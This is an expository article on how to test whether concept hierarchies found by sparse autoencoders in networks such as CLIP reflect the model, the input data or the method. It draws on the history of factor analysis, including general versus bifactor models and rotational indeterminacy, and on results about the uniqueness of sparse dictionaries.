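# How to Tell Whether a Feature Hierarchy Found in a Neural Network Is Really There

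## What a feature hierarchy is, and where one can come from

A feature hierarchy arranges the concepts inside a neural network so that general ones stand above more specific ones, as "animal" stands above "mammal" and "mammal" above "dog". Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, have published many such hierarchies. One comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions to give a picture and its matching text similar internal codes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found a "birds" feature in CLIP with various kinds of bird beneath it, including "chicken", which had roosters, hens and eggs beneath it. Angels also appeared under "birds", probably because they have wings and feathers.

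Most of this tree looks right, but that is weak evidence that it belongs to the model, because anyone who knows about poultry will recognise a sensible tree whatever produced it. The tree may reflect how CLIP organises what it has learned or which things appear together in the photographs that the researchers fed to it, or it may be a by-product of the procedure that turned CLIP's numbers into concepts. The evidence needed to show that the tree belongs to the model depends on how researchers draw such trees.

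### From activations to latents

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations. The version of CLIP in this example ends with a list of 768 numbers for each image, which can be pictured as an arrow in 768-dimensional space. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small language model in which a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper explains this by superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a mixture of many neurons. In this literature, a feature is such a direction.

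A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that researchers train to find these directions. It rebuilds each activation x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a constant offset, each d is a direction of length one, and each f is a number, zero or positive, that gives the strength of that direction in the current input. One f together with its d makes up a latent, and all the directions together make up the dictionary. The dictionary is usually much larger than the activation. Grandien and colleagues used 6,144 latents for CLIP's 768 numbers. With so many directions available, countless different sums would rebuild the same arrow, so the training has to prefer some of them. The standard version minimises

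(squared distance between x and the rebuilt x) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term, the reconstruction error, penalizes latents that don't reproduce the activation accurately. The second, the sparsity term, penalizes all latent activity, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Minimizing the two together tends to produce a description of each input that uses a few latents and leaves the rest at zero. Some SAEs instead limit the number of latents that can be active at once. In the CLIP experiments, the limit was 64 per image.

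*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) explains that the SAE method assumes that features are directions, that an activation is their sum, and that only a small share of them is active at once. An SAE returns a dictionary even if the network doesn't work this way. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against treating an SAE's output as "the" unique set of features, and it is safer to call a latent a candidate feature. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

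### How researchers read a hierarchy off an SAE

One approach is to train SAEs of several sizes on the same activations and see how the latents split as the dictionary grows. In the smallest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, with 512 latents, one latent responded to base64, a code that writes binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, three did. One responded more to letters in base64 strings, another to digits, and the third to strings that decode to ordinary text. With 16,384 there were many more. This is called feature splitting, and it suggests a hierarchy with the broad latent above the narrower ones. However, when the team traced a group of mathematics and physics latents across the three sizes, latents merged as well as split from one size to the next, and the resulting pattern was "more complex than a tree".

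Researchers disagree about what splitting reveals. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the model holds many similar features packed closely together, which a small dictionary can only summarise. Splitting could also come from the sparsity term. Suppose a model represents a labrador by adding a "dog" direction and a "labrador" direction, at right angles, each with strength 1. A dictionary with these two latents has a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent along the diagonal between them rebuilds the same activation with strength √2, about 1.41. If the dictionary has room for a latent per breed, splitting lowers the penalty, even though this imaginary model does use a general "dog" direction.

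Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves more generally that, under the standard objective, an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when another is, unless the two directions coincide. Splitting therefore cannot count as evidence against a hierarchy in the model, but it is also poor evidence for one. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the objective can favour split latents even when the underlying features have no levels. The review also found no study showing that the fragments of one split reported in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, have distinct causal roles.

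Co-activation requires only one SAE. If "chicken" is active on almost every image that activates "rooster", but "rooster" is inactive on many chicken images, then "chicken" is the natural parent. Grandien and colleagues ran 500,000 images through their SAEs and linked two latents when at least 90% of the child's activity, weighted by strength, came from images that also activated the parent. They then removed latents active on fewer than 20 images, latents with a very large number of children, and small isolated fragments, along with any direct link that a longer path already implied. A latent can keep two parents, so the result is a graph rather than a tree. Ye, O'Neill and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure*, similarly used co-activation to find "feature families" in SAEs they had trained on embeddings of whole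 documents. The approach can miss true parents, because a parent is sometimes inactive on inputs that its child already represents, a fault known as absorption.

Other researchers compare the directions themselves and treat latents that point in similar directions as related. The two kinds of evidence overlap. Li and colleagues grouped latents in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, by whether they were active in the same stretches of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Latents in the same group also tended to lie close together in space, far more than random directions would. Latents for code and mathematics formed one such region.

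Clustering can build a tree from distances, with or without an SAE. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) describes a version that averages CLIP's codes over the images of each class, then repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until one remains. A language model then labels each branching point. The procedure returns a tree for any set of points, even random ones, and the tree's shape depends on which image-and-text model supplies the codes and how heavily one prunes.

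Finally, one can build the tree into the SAE. The H-SAE of *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) has a general SAE on top and a small specialist autoencoder under each general latent, which runs only when that latent is active. *Tree SAE* (2026) also aims to learn parents and children during training. The Matryoshka SAE, from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), builds in hierarchy more loosely, by nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, which pushes the small ones toward broad concepts. CLIP's bird tree came from a variant that nests levels of sparsity instead of dictionary sizes. Grandien and colleagues therefore read the tree off the co-activation of latents whose training had already encouraged several levels of generality.

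### Model, data or method

The same study contains an example of each possible source. Among the CLIP hierarchies is a "pool" latent with swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards beneath it. Photographs of a billiard table and of a swimming pool have little in common, but an English word connects them. Because CLIP learned from captions and the SAE received none, this grouping almost certainly comes from CLIP.

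Here, "data" means the inputs researchers feed to the model during the analysis, not the data it was trained on. One parent latent, automatically labelled "asheville", responded mainly to birds flying against an open sky. Its children covered moon imagery, plants and birds. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to spurious co-occurrence, because the children shared pictures with the parent but were not kinds of anything it represented.

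Inputs can also impose order before a network is trained. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) tested whether CLIP places each concept closer to its own subordinate concepts than to concepts on other branches. For text, this order appeared only after training, but for images it was roughly present beforehand and training strengthened it. Probably pictures of similar things look enough alike that even an untrained network preserves some of the resemblance. Part of a hierarchy found among CLIP's image concepts may therefore come from the photographs alone.

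The H-SAE is the clearest example of a hierarchy that comes from the method. Its design fixes the number of parents and children in advance, so in the comparison by Grandien and colleagues it produced 361 parents with exactly 16 children each for CLIP, DINOv2 (a vision model that learns from images without text) and Gemma 4. When the team looked at the images that most strongly activated the children, they often found no common concept. One parent stood for living rooms and kitchens, but its children had no clear connection to either.

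Most trees will be less clear-cut than these. Hens and roosters look alike in photographs, CLIP may well have learned that both are chickens, and the SAE favoured features at different levels of generality, so all three sources could have contributed to the bird tree. Of the six SAE types the team tried on CLIP, only the one that produced the bird tree gave a hierarchy with substantial depth below the second level, so the step from "chicken" down to "hen" may depend as much on the choice of SAE as on CLIP.

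### The older dispute over mental abilities

Psychologists have faced a version of this problem for more than a century. If one gives a group of people several mental tests, those who do well on one tend to do well on the others. The correlation between two tests measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step. Factor analysis tries to explain a whole table of correlations by means of a few unobserved variables, the factors. The strength with which a factor bears on a test is the test's loading. In the simplest case there is one factor:

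score = loading × factor + a remainder peculiar to the test

If the scores are on a standard scale and the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 should therefore correlate at 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. The analyst infers the loadings and factors, which nobody can observe, from the observed correlations. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone extended the method to several factors. Psychologists could then combine a general factor, which affects every test, with group factors that affect only some tests, such as the verbal ones. This arrangement is the closest counterpart to a parent latent with its children.

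The argument goes back to 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's standing in several subjects with their musical talent and their ability to tell tones apart. Classics and French correlated at 0.83, classics and music at 0.63, and tone discrimination and music at 0.40. With the subjects in the right order, the correlations shrank along every row and down every column of the table, with almost no exceptions. Spearman called this gradient a hierarchy, in a different sense from the tree of concepts above. A single general factor that affected some measures more than others would produce this gradient, and Spearman concluded that "there really exists a something" that one could call general intelligence. *The Theory of General Ability* (2016), an online reissue of an early textbook chapter by William Brown and Godfrey Thomson, agrees that a general factor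 would create the pattern but considers the pattern weak grounds for inferring the factor.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, had already used dice to show that the inference can fail. Thomson built ten imaginary tests out of overlapping sets of dice, with no die counting towards more than five tests. The scores met Spearman's own criterion for a general factor although there was none. Thomson still called the existence of general ability "an entirely open question". Psychologists continue to disagree about whether factors are in the mind or in the mathematics, because different underlying arrangements can produce much the same correlations. The case for treating a factor as real, which is part of what psychologists call construct validity, therefore needs other evidence. Revelle (2023), in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, complains that psychologists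 reify hierarchical structures and calls factors "convenient fictions". Accounts of the dispute's history also take sides, and *A gaggle of g's* portrays it more as a one-sided attack from Thomson's camp than as a debate.

The comparison with SAEs is limited by a difference in the data. *The Theory of General Ability* lists Spearman's first samples as 24 village schoolchildren, 23 boys from a preparatory school and 27 adults, each of whom contributed one set of scores. A factor from such data describes how people differ from one another, and it need not match a mechanism inside any one person. An SAE's data come from many inputs to a single model. Its latents describe how CLIP's response to one photograph differs from its response to the next, which makes it more natural to look for a matching part inside the network. Psychology and SAE research share the mathematical problem of inferring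 hidden variables from things that vary together, but conclusions about what those variables are do not carry over from one to the other. A hierarchy found in one network is also no evidence about how networks in general differ.

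## Saying which kind of hierarchy is claimed

Researchers who report that a network places "labrador" under "dog" can mean different things. Some mean that whenever the network represents a labrador, it also represents a dog. Others mean that the directions for the two concepts lie close together. The psychologists' models suggest two further readings. "Dog" might be a component that shapes the activations directly, alongside a narrower one for the breed, or it might exist only as something the breeds have in common. A result can support one of these claims and contradict another, so checking a hierarchy starts with finding out which claim the researchers are making.

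### Implication trees

In an implication tree, a child is never present without its parent. The usual test is activation coverage, which *Tree SAE* defines as

coverage = (inputs on which parent and child are both active) / (inputs on which the child is active)

Researchers accept a link when coverage exceeds a chosen threshold. Coverage should be much lower when the roles of parent and child are swapped. If it is close to 1 both ways, the two latents probably represent the same thing. If inputs regularly activate the child without the parent, this refutes the claim about the latents but not a claim about the network itself, because absorption could be the cause.

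When the threshold is below 1, every link between parent and child can pass even if a grandchild doesn't imply its grandparent. Suppose "dog" is active on 1,000 inputs and "animal" on 900 of them, and all 50 inputs that activate "labrador" fall among the other 100. Both links pass a 90% threshold, yet "animal" is never active together with "labrador". Anyone who claims three levels of implication therefore has to check grandparents as well as parents. A published graph may not show whether the grandparent link holds. Grandien and colleagues prune redundant direct links, so their finished graph looks the same whether the link from grandparent to grandchild was strong or missing.

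High coverage can also mean very little, since a latent that is active on every input covers every other latent perfectly. *Tree SAE* describes a milder case, a latent that was active on 20% of the test tokens and had no discernible meaning, yet perfectly covered most of the rarer, interpretable latents. Another latent responded mainly to words for times, such as "today" and "morning", but one of its apparent children responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". This happened because the parent was weakly active on those words, and the formula counts any activity above zero. The paper concludes that coverage is necessary but not sufficient for a parent-child link. It therefore also trains a simple classifier to detect the child's concept in the activations, and requires the directions of both parent and child to line up with the classifier's direction.

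An implication tree can be sound without being a taxonomy. Grandien and colleagues count "tennis racket" as a child of "tennis" because it is a more specific thing within the scope of the general one, although a racket is not a kind of tennis. By that standard, the eggs under CLIP's "chicken" are correctly placed. Claiming that each child is a kind of its parent requires more evidence. The team lists separate requirements for a good hierarchy, including that children be more specific than their parents and that siblings resemble one another. A hierarchy can satisfy implication and still fail these requirements. In the H-SAE, which guarantees implication by design, hardly any children were more specific than their parents by the team's measure.

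### Similarity trees

Concepts that are close together in a similarity tree should have similar directions. This is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that are the same, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

Nava and Wyart (2026) make this loose idea precise in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They measure how close two words are by counting the steps between them in WordNet, a database that links English nouns to more general nouns. They assume that the association between two words in text depends only on the number of steps and weakens with each one. For a small tree of organisms, they fitted the curve 1.967 × e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of steps, so each extra step reduces the association by about 71%.

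From this assumption they prove that the principal components of word vectors built from such statistics separate the branches of the tree from coarse to fine. Principal components are the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, ranked by how much variation each captures. In the organism tree, the first component is roughly the same for all the words. The second separates plants from animals, and the next two together separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Later components make finer distinctions, such as between daisy and poppy. Nava and Wyart found this pattern in word2vec, an older method that derives word vectors from co-occurrence, and in the vectors that Google's Gemma 2B uses to score possible next words. They conclude that the pattern can arise from word statistics without any hierarchy-specific mechanism in the model.

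If similarity depends only on distance in the tree, the two lower similarities among any three concepts at the same depth should be equal, and finding them unequal would refute the claim. Labradors and poodles are both dogs, so they should be equally similar to Siamese cats. The months of the year fail this test. January resembles February and February resembles March, but January and March are less alike, so the two lower similarities are unequal. Word vectors for the months tend to form a circle, though a clustering program would still produce a tree from them. Real data will never give exact equality, so a difference counts against the tree only if it is larger than noise would produce.

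Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can group "dog" with "labrador" but cannot identify which is the parent. Its value also depends on whether the "labrador" direction means the network's whole representation of a labrador, including everything that makes it a dog, or only what distinguishes labradors from other dogs.

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) uses whole representations. Averaged over layers and WordNet pairs, the similarity between parent and child was about 0.72. The refinement, meaning child minus parent, was almost at right angles to the parent, and the refinements for two siblings had a similarity of about −0.30. These figures imply that a typical refinement is nearly as long as the parent vector. If all refinements had the same length, two siblings would have a similarity of about 0.37, which agrees with the paper's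 finding that siblings resemble each other less than they resemble their parent. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) makes explicit that the closeness of the children and the right angle are separate conditions, and a network could satisfy either without the other.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) works with refinements instead. Its "conditional orthogonality" requires directions at different levels of the hierarchy to be at right angles, but allows those at the same level to overlap. A similarity of 0 between a parent latent and a child latent is therefore what conditional orthogonality requires, though it would count against a similarity tree of whole representations.

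The same paper introduces the MP-SAE, an SAE built around this idea. It picks the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and picks the next direction to match what remains. The remainder is always at right angles to the direction just chosen. Grandien and colleagues trained an MP-SAE on CLIP and looked for implications, which are a different kind of hierarchy from the one the MP-SAE was designed for. They got an empty graph, because MP-SAE training discourages similar latents from being active together.

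### Higher-order and bifactor structures

The other two claims come from psychology and concern how something general affects particular measurements. A set of nine tests might include three each of verbal ability, spatial ability and memory. In a higher-order model, general ability affects the score on a spelling test only through verbal ability. Cucina and Byle (2017) point out in *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* that the narrower ability then acts as a bottleneck. If it is only weakly related to general ability, so is every test that depends on it. In a bifactor model, the general factor affects each test directly, and each group factor also affects the tests in one group. Holzinger and Swineford (1937) illustrated this model with fourteen tests in *The Bi-factor method*.

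The algebra shows how close the two models are. Let g be general ability and F verbal ability, both scaled to have a variance of 1. The second-order loading γ gives the strength of g's effect on F, and the first-order loading λ gives the strength of F's effect on a test score x. (This λ has nothing to do with the sparsity weight of an SAE.) The higher-order model consists of two equations:

F = γg + √(1−γ²) s

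x = λF + u

Here s is the part of verbal ability that is unrelated to general ability, and u is whatever is peculiar to the test. Putting the first equation into the second gives

x = λγ g + λ√(1−γ²) s + u

This rewriting is the Schmid-Leiman transformation, published in 1957. The result looks like a bifactor model, with a general loading of λγ and a specific loading of λ√(1−γ²), but the claim about how ability works is unchanged. A table in which every test loads on both a general and a group factor is therefore not evidence against a higher-order structure. Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, also warn about how factors are labelled. It would be a mistake to call the s in the last equation verbal ability, because it is only what remains of verbal ability after general ability is removed.

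The trace that the higher-order model leaves is in the ratios. If one divides a test's general loading by its specific loading, λ cancels and γ/√(1−γ²) remains, which is the same for every test in a group. Suppose the three tests in each group have first-order loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the second-order loadings of the groups are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5:

| Group | γ | General loadings | Specific loadings | Ratio |
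|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.8 | 0.64, 0.56, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.42, 0.36 | 1.33 |
| Spatial | 0.6 | 0.48, 0.42, 0.36 | 0.64, 0.56, 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Memory | 0.5 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.69, 0.61, 0.52 | 0.58 |

The 18 loadings in the table follow from only 12 numbers, nine values of λ and three of γ. In a bifactor model, all 18 can vary freely. The difference is six because the second and third tests in each of the three groups must have the same ratio as the first. Yung, Thissen and McLeod (1999), in *On the Relationship between the Higher-Order Factor Model and the Hierarchical Factor Model*, proved that the higher-order model is a special case of the model without these constraints. They also showed that adding direct paths from the general factor to the tests can turn any unconstrained model into a higher-order one. The bifactor model can therefore fit anything the higher-order model fits,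 so a better fit is only weak evidence for the bifactor model.

Loadings can't be observed directly, but the constraint also restricts the correlations between tests, which can be. In the example, the first and third verbal tests correlate with the second verbal test at 0.56 and 0.42, a ratio of 1.33. They correlate with the first spatial test at 0.31 and 0.23, again a ratio of 1.33. Under the higher-order model, this ratio must be the same for every other test, inside the group or outside it.

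If the third verbal test instead has a general loading of 0.36 and a specific loading of 0.48, the two factors together still explain the same share of its variance. But its correlations fall to 0.40 with the second verbal test and 0.17 with the first spatial test, and the ratios become 1.39 and 1.78. This refutes the higher-order model but is consistent with the bifactor model. The bifactor model would fail if the ratio differed between outside tests, say 1.78 for the spatial tests and 1.2 for the memory tests, because its general factor is the only thing that connects the groups. With real samples, both comparisons have to allow for chance variation.

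Kan and colleagues note that without the constraint, the general factor of a bifactor model is no longer the same variable as the g of the higher-order model, and that the meaning of the group factors becomes unclear. In the higher-order model, the group factors are at least what remains of named abilities after g is accounted for.

### How much of a score is general

Both models allow one to ask how much the general factor contributes to a person's total score. Zinbarg, Revelle and colleagues (2005), in *Cronbach's α, Revelle's β, and McDonald's ωH*, define omega-hierarchical as

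ωh = (sum of the general loadings)² / variance of the total score

The general loadings in the table add up to 3.99, which gives 15.92 when squared. The specific loadings, summed within each group and then squared, contribute 7.72, and the variance unique to single tests contributes 4.53. The variance of the total score is therefore 28.17. The general factor's share of this variance, ωh, is 15.92/28.17, or about 0.57. The share from all the factors together, omega total, is about 0.84.

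The 0.57 can make the general factor look stronger than it is in the individual tests, where it supplies only 42% of the variance that the factors explain. Its share of the total score's variance is higher because adding up scores reinforces whatever all the tests share, while the group factors partly average out. Doubling the battery to six groups with the same loadings would raise ωh to about 0.72, even though the general factor would affect no test more strongly than before. Revelle makes the same point about adding group factors. A high omega total doesn't show that there is a general factor either, because, as Zinbarg and colleagues note, a set of tests without one can still give a reliable total score.

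*Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Cardiac Distress Inventory* (2026) shows the gap in real data from a questionnaire on distress after heart disease. Omega total was 0.968 but ωh was only 0.591, and the general factor accounted for about 36% of the items' common variance. The second-order loadings ranged from 0.273 to 0.654, and the paper suggests that this unevenness could mean the data violate the Schmid-Leiman constraint. That seems mistaken, because the constraint applies within groups, and the worked example satisfies it exactly with three different values of γ. The transformation's output also could not reveal a violation, because the transformation itself imposes constant ratios.

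### From test scores to features

In a network, the closest counterpart to a bifactor structure is a parent direction with a refinement added to it. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* builds the H-SAE on this pattern. The representation of "corgi" is the sum of a vector for "dog" and a vector for "corgi, given that it is a dog", and both vectors contribute directly to the activation.

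A parent that is only what its children share is closer to the higher-order case. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for such shared parts by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the first SAE's dictionary directions. The meta-SAE split a latent for Einstein into components for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The method resembles second-order factoring, in which psychologists analyse the factors from a first analysis.

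The two descriptions can fit the same vectors. Suppose each breed's direction is a "dog" vector plus a refinement, and the refinements sum to zero. The "dog" vector is then the average of the breed directions, and we can't tell from the geometry whether the network uses it separately. If we define the parent as the average of its children, the differences between children and parent are also at right angles to the parent on average, whatever the vectors are.

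The two cases differ in how the parts vary. If the network had only a direction for each breed, every labrador image would contain the "dog" part and the "labrador" part in a fixed proportion, because a single strength would scale both. With a separate "dog" direction, the proportion could change from image to image, and the network could represent a blurred photograph as a dog of no particular breed. The fixed proportion is the closest analogue to the constant ratios of the higher-order model, although it is constant across inputs rather than across the tests in a group. Finding out whether later layers respond to the "dog" part by itself still takes an intervention.

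Beyond this the analogy weakens quickly. The counterpart of a test score in an SAE is one of the numbers in the activation, a latent's strength corresponds to a factor, and the entries of its direction are the loadings. But "dog" and its refinements are typically spread over all 768 of CLIP's numbers, so there are no separate groups of variables within which to compare ratios. One could instead treat the activations of the child latents as the tests, but a general factor that raises all of them should make them correlate positively, and mutually exclusive breeds don't. If each breed latent is active on 1% of inputs and no two are ever active together, the correlation between any two is about −0.01. A perfect taxonomy of such breeds would therefore show no general factor, and positive correlations between siblings may only mean that the photographs often contain several animals.

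Implication also conflicts with the assumption, common to bifactor models, that the general and group factors are uncorrelated. If "dog" is active on 10% of inputs and "corgi" on 1%, always together with "dog", their correlation is about 0.30. No implication tree can make this correlation zero. Omega-hierarchical has no obvious use here either, because psychologists add up test scores to use the total, but nobody has a use for the sum of latents' activations.

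Meta-SAEs also differ from second-order factoring in the data they use. Psychologists factor the correlations between first-order factors, which reflect how abilities vary together across people. A meta-SAE is trained only on the latents' directions, not their activations, and it can give a child more than one parent. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents for these, but the sparsity term can lead a larger one to learn all nine combinations, such as "blue square". "Blue" and "square" are then both parents of "blue square", but neither is above the other, so what looks like a level of hierarchy is a combination of two independent properties.

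The same team found that the shared components of a large dictionary resemble the latents of a smaller one. A parent can therefore have its own latent in a small SAE but exist only as a common part of several latents in a large SAE of the same network. Shared parts also depend on how the SAE is trained. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) penalised an SAE whenever a small meta-SAE could easily rebuild its directions from shared parts. Replacing the real activations of GPT-2 large with this SAE's output raised the model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an otherwise identical SAE without the penalty. If an SAE with fewer shared parts can rebuild the activations almost as well, the shared parts in an ordinary SAE are weak evidence that the network itself has a higher-order structure.

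## Checking whether the data can determine the structure

Two different structures can fit the same data exactly. When they do, collecting more data of the same kind won't show which is right. Even a careful measurement of the link between a parent and a child is little evidence that the link exists if another structure fits equally well without it. Factor analysts encountered this problem early, and it can arise with only four variables.

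### A general factor from unrelated tests

Suppose that tests A and B correlate at 0.64, as do C and D, but neither A nor B correlates with C or D. The obvious explanation is two unrelated factors, one for each pair, with each test loading 0.8 on its pair's factor. The loadings form a table Λ with a row for each test and a column for each factor. To get the correlation between two different tests, we multiply their rows term by term and add the products. These correlations are the off-diagonal entries of ΛΛᵀ, where Λᵀ is Λ with its rows and columns exchanged.

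Now turn both factors through the same angle. A rotation matrix T describes the turn, and it has the property that TTᵀ = I, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The new loadings are ΛT, and

(ΛT)(ΛT)ᵀ = ΛTTᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

The correlations are the same whatever the angle. Statisticians call this rotational indeterminacy. A turn of 45 degrees has the following effect:

| Test | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | "General factor" | Contrast |
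|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| B | 0.80 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| C | 0 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| D | 0 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

For A and B, both products are 0.32, and they add up to 0.64 as before. For A and C, they are 0.32 and −0.32, which cancel. An analyst who saw only the last two columns could report a general factor with two branches beneath it, even though the pairs have nothing in common.

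Principal component analysis does not solve this. When the two pairs of tests are uncorrelated, the first two components explain equal variance, so software may return either version. If the pairs correlate at just 0.05, software returns the general version, and all four tests load on the first component at 0.66. So a first component can load about equally on every test even when the branches share almost nothing.

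*Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) traces the formal version of the objection to a 1956 paper by Anderson and Rubin. If the factors follow a Gaussian distribution, every rotation fits the data equally well, even when we look beyond the correlations. Rohe and Zeng also quote the conventional reaction: if we can rotate factors freely, "how on Earth can we interpret them?"

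### Simple structure, and what it can recover

Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation that leaves as many loadings as possible at zero, a criterion he called simple structure. In the example, the original solution has a zero in every row and the rotated one has none, so the rule selects the original, with its two separate pairs. Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, automates the choice by scoring a mixture of large and small loadings higher than a set of medium ones. In this example, that amounts to comparing the sums of the fourth powers of the loadings, which are 1.64 for the original solution and 0.82 for the rotated one.

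If this rule is used only as a convention, it favors structures without a hierarchy. A general factor affects every test, so it has no zero loadings. Thurstone also wanted only a few tests to load on both of any two factors, but in a bifactor structure every verbal test loads on both the general factor and the verbal one. The rule would break up a real general factor as readily as the spurious one in the table.

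Thurstone thought that good data could make simple structure more than a convention. In a plot of one factor's entries against another's, a convincing solution shows two streaks of points running out from the centre, and the axes belong along those streaks. If the points are spread evenly inside a circle, there is no reason to prefer one position for the axes over another.

Rohe and Zeng side with Thurstone for a reason that goes back to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who showed that among distributions of independent variables, only the Gaussian looks the same after every rotation. Suppose two unrelated things each appear in one photograph in ten, and we score each as 1 when present and 0 when absent. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated, so correlations alone cannot determine whether the factors are the original two scores or their sum and difference. But the sum and difference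 are not independent, because whenever the sum is 0, the difference is 0 too. Independent component analysis, which Pierre Comon formalised in 1994, uses this kind of dependence to recover the original variables, provided at most one of them is Gaussian.

Rohe and Zeng prove that Varimax can do the same if the factors are independent and leptokurtic (roughly, heavier-tailed than a Gaussian). Sparse factors can meet the second requirement, because any variable that is exactly zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, is leptokurtic. When they plotted the principal components of word use in 300,000 *New York Times* articles, they found Thurstone's streaks, and Varimax lined up the streaks with the axes.

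Latents easily meet the sparsity requirement. In the CLIP experiments of Grandien and colleagues, at most 64 of 6,144 latents were active on an image, so the average latent was inactive on about 99% of images. The latents must also be independent, but "corgi" can't be independent of "dog" if it occurs only when "dog" does. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023), which develops a variant of the method, also assumes independent factors. These results therefore give good grounds for trusting a rotation that separates unrelated concepts, but they don't cover the nested concepts in an implication tree.

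### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Without sparsity, an autoencoder would have a worse version of the rotation problem. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* that training a linear autoencoder with fewer latents than inputs determines only a subspace, the set of all points that its directions can reach by scaling and addition. Any invertible mixture of the directions works equally well. An SAE's sparsity requirement narrows the choice among these mixtures, as simple structure narrowed the choice among rotations for Thurstone.

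Mathematicians ask two questions about uniqueness. The first is whether an activation vector has only one sparse description in a given dictionary, and the second is whether the data also determine the dictionary.

For a given dictionary, the classical condition for descriptions to be unique is that the dictionary's spark is greater than 2k, where k is the largest number of latents a description may use. The spark is the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. If two different descriptions rebuilt the same vector, subtracting one from the other would leave a weighted sum of at most 2k directions that equals zero. Those directions would be linearly dependent, so the spark could not be greater than 2k.

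Computing the spark of a large dictionary is infeasible, so people use stricter conditions that are easier to check. A standard one requires the absolute cosine similarity between any two directions to be below 1/(2k − 1), which is about 0.008 for the 64 active latents in the CLIP experiments. But by the Welch bound, any set of 6,144 directions in 768 dimensions includes at least one pair with an absolute similarity of about 0.034 or more. Every dictionary of this size with 64 active latents therefore fails the test, so failing it isn't evidence that the dictionary's descriptions are ambiguous.

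The dictionary itself can be unique only up to reordering and rescaling. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, prove that under the spark condition, sufficiently varied data determine the rest, and that moderate noise causes only moderate errors. With m latents, they show that

m(k − 1) × (number of ways to choose k latents from m) + m

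suitably chosen inputs are enough. For 6,144 latents with 64 active, this comes to more than 10¹⁵⁸ inputs, whereas Grandien and colleagues had 500,000. Far fewer inputs may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not promise it.

"Sufficiently varied" means that each latent is the only one common to all the combinations in which it appears. Garfinkle and Hillar call this the singleton intersection property. It fails in a hierarchy where "labrador" appears only together with "dog", because every combination that contains "labrador" also contains "dog".

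### Identifiability for SAEs

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) adapts these ideas to SAEs. The paper considers two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data from the same source. The SAE model is nearly identifiable if a single reordering of the latents, along with changes of sign, brings both their dictionaries and their activations into close agreement. This definition does not refer to the network's real features, so two SAEs could agree perfectly and both misdescribe the network. If they disagree, however, at least one of them is wrong.

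Their first theorem shows that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable activations. In a two-dimensional example, the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first two, each with strength 1, and also the sum of the last two, each with strength 0.75. Both descriptions are exact and use two latents, so two SAEs could share all four directions and still activate entirely different latents on this input.

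The theorem shows only that some dictionaries have this fault, but there are signs of it in practice. Nelson and colleagues trained standard SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with different random seeds. Matched directions had an average similarity of 0.81, but the sets of active latents overlapped by only 40%. A similarity tree is built from the directions and an implication tree from the activations, so the similarity tree could stay much the same after retraining even when the implication tree changes.

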